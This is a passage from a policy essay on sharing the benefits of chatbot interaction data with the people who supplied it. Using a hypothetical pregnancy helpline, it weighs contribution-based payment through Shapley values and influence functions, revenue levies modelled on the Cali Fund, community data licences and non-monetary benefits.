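The women still using the line on its last day have the clearest claim. If 100,000 women sign up each year and each uses the line for about six months, some 50,000 will be partway through when it closes, with on average half of the $2.50 cost of serving each woman still to be spent. Serving them until they no longer need the line, while taking no new users, would cost about $62,500, or an eighth of what the service cost over two years. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because salaries don't shrink as users leave. If the assistant has proved useful and safe, the Declaration would require this in a trial, and the ministry's decision to call the project a service is not a good reason to offer less.

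The principle of reasonable availability extends what is owed to women who become pregnant later. Keeping the line open for them costs $250,000 a year, and giving the ministry the model for free covers only part of that. The women send about 1.5 million messages a year. Even at four cents each, the cost of a whole consultation in Nairobi, the model fees would be $60,000. The rest pays for nurses, text messages and support. A company that hands over the model and leaves is like a drug maker that registers a drug no clinic stocks. To satisfy the principle, someone has to agree before the launch to pay the other $190,000.

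Under fair benefits, the women and the ministry could choose something else. If a rural nurse costs $5,000 a year, the same $250,000 would employ 50, and a district with no clinic might well prefer that. Officials might prefer a computer centre in the capital, so women who have used the line should take part in the choice.

London and Zollman's race to the bottom is less of a threat here than in drug trials. A drug company can test a malaria drug in any of a dozen countries, but an AI company can collect messages in this language only where people speak it. This gives the ministry an unusually strong bargaining position, but only until the company has the messages, just as a country's position under the Nagoya Protocol weakens once a company has a sample of its bacterium.

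The two positions differ most if the evaluation goes badly. Suppose the graded messages show that the assistant misses too many emergencies, and the ministry rightly shuts it down. Under reasonable availability, the women then get only the finding, because there is no product worth having. Under fair benefits, they still have a claim, because they contributed the messages and took the risk of bad advice, and the company can use the messages to build something better. This is a serious advantage of fair benefits for interaction data, which can remain valuable long after the product it came from has failed.

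## How benefit sharing for interaction data could work

If the women who used the hypothetical pregnancy line still have a claim to benefits after the line fails, someone has to decide who provides the benefit, how to calculate its size, who receives it, and whether it should be money.

### Who should pay

Whoever profits from reusing the messages should pay, and that is often not the organisation running the service. Noora Health and HelpMum use messages to improve their own free services, so charging them would leave less money for women's care. A company that sells a model trained on the messages is a better candidate, as is a developer that tests its commercial models on them, even if it has never dealt with the users.

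A size threshold would exempt most charities. The Cali Fund, the UN's voluntary levy on companies that use genetic sequence data, has one based on assets, sales and profit. OpenAI would exceed it. The company behind the pregnancy line, which earns $1.3 million from its model, probably would not, although the model learned a whole language from the women who use the line. A contract with the ministry suits that company better than a levy, because both sides know which deployment supplied the data.

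### Paying for what each person's data added

The intuitive rule is to pay people in proportion to what their data contributed. The best-known way to calculate each person's contribution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort. Researchers who apply it to training data call it Data Shapley. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes proposals to use the Shapley value to pay publishers and other copyright owners.

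Suppose the pregnancy line's messages come in a northern and a southern dialect. The model would earn $1 million with the northern messages alone, $700,000 with the southern ones alone, and $1.3 million with both.

1. Add the northern messages first. They bring in $1 million, and the southern ones then add $300,000.
2. Add the southern messages first. They bring in $700,000, and the northern ones then add $600,000.
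3. Average the two orders. The northern women get $800,000 and the southern women $500,000.

This gives the women everything because it leaves out the company, without which the messages would earn nothing. If the company counts as a third contributor, the same averaging over all six orders gives it about $717,000 and leaves the women $583,000, or $2.92 each. That is only 42 cents more than the free service costs, whereas the shortfall was $3.50 when rival developers bid for the collection. Even an exact calculation would not settle what is fair, because someone must first decide who counts as a contributor.

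The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because each figure in the example needs a separately trained model. Two dialects need three models. Twenty sources need more than a million, and if each of the 200,000 women is a source, the number of models has more than 60,000 digits. Researchers therefore sample the possible orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders and a small stand-in model, but for 200,000 women that could still require 12.8 million rounds of training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this repeated training by scoring the examples while a single model trains, which adds almost no time.

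Cheaper arithmetic doesn't make the individual sums any larger. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, proved that under certain assumptions one contributor's value settles near

value ≈ (n / n̄) × c × (ln I) / I

where I is the number of contributors, n is the size of her data, n̄ is the average size, and c measures how far her data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the model. Going from 1,000 contributors to 200,000 cuts her value by a factor of about 110. And if her messages resemble everyone else's, c is close to zero, so she gets almost nothing however many she sent. Paying more for an unusual dialect may be reasonable, but two women who sent 15 messages each would receive different sums for reasons that neither could check.

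### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Influence functions instead estimate, without retraining the model, how one of its answers would change if a particular training example had been missing.

1. Take an answer and compute the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely.
2. Compute the same kind of direction for the training example.
3. Compare the two, correcting for how sharply the model's errors change near its current parameters. If they point the same way, the example probably pushed the model towards the answer.

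In symbols, the score of a training example d for an answer q is

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient (the direction and steepness of its change) and H supplies the correction in step 3.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end chips. But their speed tests scored 512 training passages at a time, and the pregnancy line has 300,000 training messages, nearly 600 times as many.

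Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters a set of invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. When a single document stated each fact, the TRAK method found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's rate fell less, from 70% to 45%. The methods averaged over whole documents, which diluted the effect of the few words that mattered. Scoring only those words with a different error measure raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but the test data were much cleaner than the women's messages, thousands of which ask about the same swelling or the same missed kicks.

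Even if a method accurately measures how much each person's data contributed to an output, the payer may be able to lower the bill. A model makes small errors on text it has learned well, so the gradient for that text is small and its contribution score tends to fall. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested this on a small model trained on 20 old books, 15 of which they treated as belonging to authors who were owed money. At first the authors received 72 cents of every dollar. Extra training on their books cut this to 65 cents under TRAK. When the developer also made the model partly unlearn the free books, the authors got 26 cents, although a judging model could more easily tell which book the output resembled. Under another method, LoGra, they still got 60 cents.

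In that experiment, the accuracy of the developer's model at predicting the authors' text fell from 68% to 48%. A company that wanted a good product would not go that far. But companies already do a milder version of this with users' messages, and an auditor could not easily tell ordinary engineering from an attempt to save money.

Researchers do not currently use any of these methods to price test data. The methods score the examples that changed a model, and test items don't change it. The 5,000 graded messages may be the most valuable thing the company took from the women, but a scheme that pays for influence on the model would pay them nothing for those messages.

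*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for further work on attribution methods that are both efficient and faithful to the model. Until such methods exist, payment by contribution makes sense for a handful of large sources, such as two health ministries or a radio archive, because the developer can measure each source's contribution by training without it, but it makes little sense for millions of people who each typed a few questions.

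### A levy on the whole company

The alternative is to charge companies without asking whose data they used. Biodiversity negotiators chose this approach for the Cali Fund after judging that tracing genetic sequences was not practical, according to a Convention on Biological Diversity paper from June 2026. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it had to say how much of its income came from conversations in Hindi.

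The choice between revenue and profit matters a great deal. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. At the Cali Fund's rates, it would owe

0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year on revenue

or 1% of profit, which is nothing, because OpenAI is running a loss. AI developers may lose money for years while they gather users and data, so a charge on profit would miss them at the time when they are collecting the most. Revenue is the better base.

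If a billion people use the company's products, $50 million comes to five cents each. Sending the money would cost more than that in many countries, and five cents would make little difference to anyone. Pooled, the $50 million would run a service like the pregnancy line for 20 million women at $2.50 each. India's 100 million weekly ChatGPT users would account for $5 million of it, enough to employ 1,000 rural nurses for a year at $5,000 each. Someone who wrote nothing may then benefit as much as someone who wrote a great deal, but clinics and schools also serve people regardless of how much they contributed.

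No formula gives the right rate. One way to test a proposed rate is to compare the money it would raise with the cost of the work it has to fund. If it costs $100,000 a year to pay people to write test questions, grade answers and report faults in one language, $50 million a year would cover 500 languages. But the Cali Fund's rate looks far too low for a specialised company. It would raise $1,300 a year from the company behind the pregnancy line, less than a cent for each woman. This is another reason to use a contract with such a company and keep the levy for general chatbots.

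### The formula decides who gets the money

Seemingly technical choices about how to divide a pool of money can greatly change how much each recipient gets. Makowska-Curran (2026) calculated this effect for the Cali Fund in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a London School of Economics working paper. The fund's members have named three criteria for dividing the money: how rich a country's biodiversity is, where the sequenced organisms came from, and how much help the country needs to build capacity.

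If the formula is based only on where the sequences came from, African states get 6.4% of the money. A group made up mostly of Western European and other wealthy countries gets 47.8%, because their scientists have sequenced so much of their own wildlife. If the criteria are weighted equally, African states gain about $140 million a year after subtracting what their own companies would pay in. Changing how the formula combines and scales the criteria reduced the wealthy group's share by up to 13.3 percentage points, without changing the stated weights.

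The same thing would happen with interaction data. Suppose three language groups share a fund, and the formula gives equal weight to each group's share of the messages and its share of the need. One version of the formula averages the two shares. The other multiplies them, takes the square root and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Language group | Share of messages | Share of need | Gets, if averaged | Gets, if multiplied |
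|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fairly well served | 60% | 10% | 35% | 33% |
| Middling | 38% | 40% | 39% | 53% |
| Small, badly served | 2% | 50% | 26% | 14% |

The smallest group loses nearly half its money even though the fund's weights stay the same. If the fund paid by number of messages alone, that group would get 2%. People don't use a chatbot much if it handles their language badly, so paying by volume favors groups that already have a working product. A fund for underserved groups should base payments mostly on need, measured for instance by the number of speakers and how far the model's test scores in their language lag behind its scores in English.

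### Schemes that already exist for language data

Several organisations already share benefits from speech and text in neglected languages, mostly by controlling access to the data.

The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms depending on where the data's user is based. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, explains that users in Africa and other countries outside the World Bank's high-income group get the data on roughly open terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's owners ask for, which may be money, computing, training or a part in building the system. A "split sheet" records who contributed to the dataset and the percentage each person contributed.

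So far one dataset uses the licence. It is a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers, and the people who made it chose the licence themselves in workshops. Tarkowski reports no payments under the licence and doubts that communities could easily detect violations. He adds that Chinese companies owe nothing, because China is not in the high-income group. A related arrangement covers recordings in 39 Pakistani languages. According to Werd I/O's *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, research use is free and for-profit technology companies have to negotiate.

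*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes terms for using speech data that the South African company Lelapa AI helped write. The company wanted to treat African users differently from others. Research use is free, African companies pay no fee, and other companies pay for commercial use. All the proceeds must fund more speech recordings, so income from past speakers' data pays future speakers. For the first dataset, eight paid speakers read aloud ten hours of isiXhosa. Further training on it cut a speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31%.

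Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand the ten hours of recordings to 893 within a year, but the stated assumptions don't seem to support this. Monthly fees that start at 1% of the cost of the original recordings and grow by 20% a quarter would total about 16% of that cost over the year, which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price.

Karya, a non-profit in India, has paid out far more because it pays people for the work itself. By July 2026 it had distributed $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That averages about $22 each, though many have probably done little work. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and that all revenue from any resale went to the workers who made the data, in proportion to their hours. Grants covered Karya's staff salaries. Karya still promises royalties,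 but it publishes a total only for wages. Some of its largest projects were unlikely to produce royalties because it gave the results away. One of them, Project Vaani, paid 48,000 people to record Indian dialects for an open dataset.

The Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace for such datasets. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) said in May that more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets there. Owners can vet each buyer and set a price. They keep the whole fee, and the buyer pays the platform a further 5%. According to Pangeanic, a language-technology company, paid datasets went on sale there on 30 July. Pangeanic and Karya both offer some of their own. How much owners earn will depend on whether buyers will pay for speech data when they can still find plenty online for free.

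### Why chat logs are harder to license

These schemes work, to the extent they do, because a community or non-profit holds the recordings and buyers must ask for access. With chat logs, the developer already has the data. A licence therefore gives the women who use the pregnancy line no leverage over the company unless the ministry writes that leverage into the contract before launch or keeps the messages on its own computers.

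Recordings are also much less private than pregnancy questions. The isiXhosa speakers read from a government magazine, and they knew that companies would listen. Selling pregnancy questions, even at a good price for the women, would repeat what made people angry about Crisis Text Line. A wage also wouldn't reflect the value of what the women gave, because the company wants what they say when they are worried and nobody is paying them to say it. If each message took a minute to write, 15 of them at Karya's 2023 rate would earn $1.25, half of what the free service costs to provide.

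Paid work can still replace some chat logs. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) records that paid community members in a project called Samiksha helped collect more than 20,000 everyday queries for testing AI models in eleven Indian languages. That is four times the size of the pregnancy line's test set, and the contributors knew what they were contributing to. But a woman paid to imagine an emergency may describe it more clearly than one who is having it, so the operator would also need some real messages to check the paid ones against.

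### Benefits other than money

A company can often provide something worth far more to a language community than it costs the company.

| Benefit | Who gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance in the language | Everyone who uses the model in it, including later users | Worth little to people who cannot afford the model |
| Open test sets | Local developers, ministries and rival companies | Real messages are too private to publish |
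| Local jobs | The people who write, record and grade | Few jobs, and they tend to need schooling |
| Free access | Current users | The company can end it |

Companies most like to offer better performance as the benefit, and it can be substantial. In the Nandurbar district of Maharashtra, Karya worked with the local administration and more than 400 native speakers on the first complete language systems for Bhili, which has about ten million speakers. Bhili speakers can now get farming advice from an AI in their own language. But a company that wants to sell to them would improve its system's Bhili anyway. Better performance counts as sharing only when the company does more than its own interest requires, such as supporting a language whose speakers will never be profitable customers.

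Open test sets are the most underrated of the four. If the ministry paid midwives and mothers to write 1,000 questions and published them with grading rubrics, any developer could measure how well its model handled the language, and the ministry could compare products before buying one. It should keep some questions private in case the published ones leak into training data. Te Hiku Media would object that outsiders are better placed to profit from this openness. That objection is strong for recordings of elders but weaker for test questions, which are meant to show outsiders where their products fail.

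Jobs bring in cash, though not always for the poorest. Karya's average worker is a woman in her early twenties with eleven or twelve years of schooling, and 72% of its workers had no income of their own before. The jobs are a real gain for a group with few other openings, but they do nothing for an older woman who cannot read, who may be the person the assistant understands least. Free access to the assistant would reach her, provided the company has promised to continue it.

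### What companies would say against a levy

Whether a levy would deter companies from serving poor countries depends on what is charged. A charge for using data in a particular language gives developers a reason to leave that language out. The African licences run this risk, since a foreign company can skip the dataset and ignore isiXhosa. A charge on total revenue avoids this because the company owes the same whether or not its model supports isiXhosa. The revenue charge is also small. At 0.1%, it is 40 paise on a 399-rupee monthly subscription and zero on a free service.

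Free access is partial payment, though companies can argue that it is enough. A fair scheme might let them deduct it from their levy, but only at what the service costs to run. At the list price of $54 a year, a million free ChatGPT Go subscriptions would be worth $54 million, which would cancel OpenAI's entire levy. Free access also doesn't help people in the same language community who have no phone.

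The hardest objection is that voluntary schemes raise very little. Makowska-Curran estimates that the Cali Fund could collect $3.6 billion a year if every eligible company paid and about $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary participation. By October 2026 it had received $7,085. She warns that early years would fall short of such estimates, but the actual shortfall is much larger than she suggests. In her model, information and AI companies would supply about $900 million (25.2% of the total) if everyone paid, but only about $100 million (11.1%) under voluntary participation. The lower figure excludes companies based in the United States, which has not joined the convention.

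The payment has to be compulsory, and there are two plausible ways to make it so. Where a government commissions the service, it can put the terms in the contract, as WHO did with vaccine makers that wanted flu samples. This approach looks promising for AI because there are few leading developers and they keep needing fresh data. When people download a chatbot for themselves, there is no such contract, so a parliament would have to tax the revenue that AI companies earn in its country and keep the money out of the general budget.
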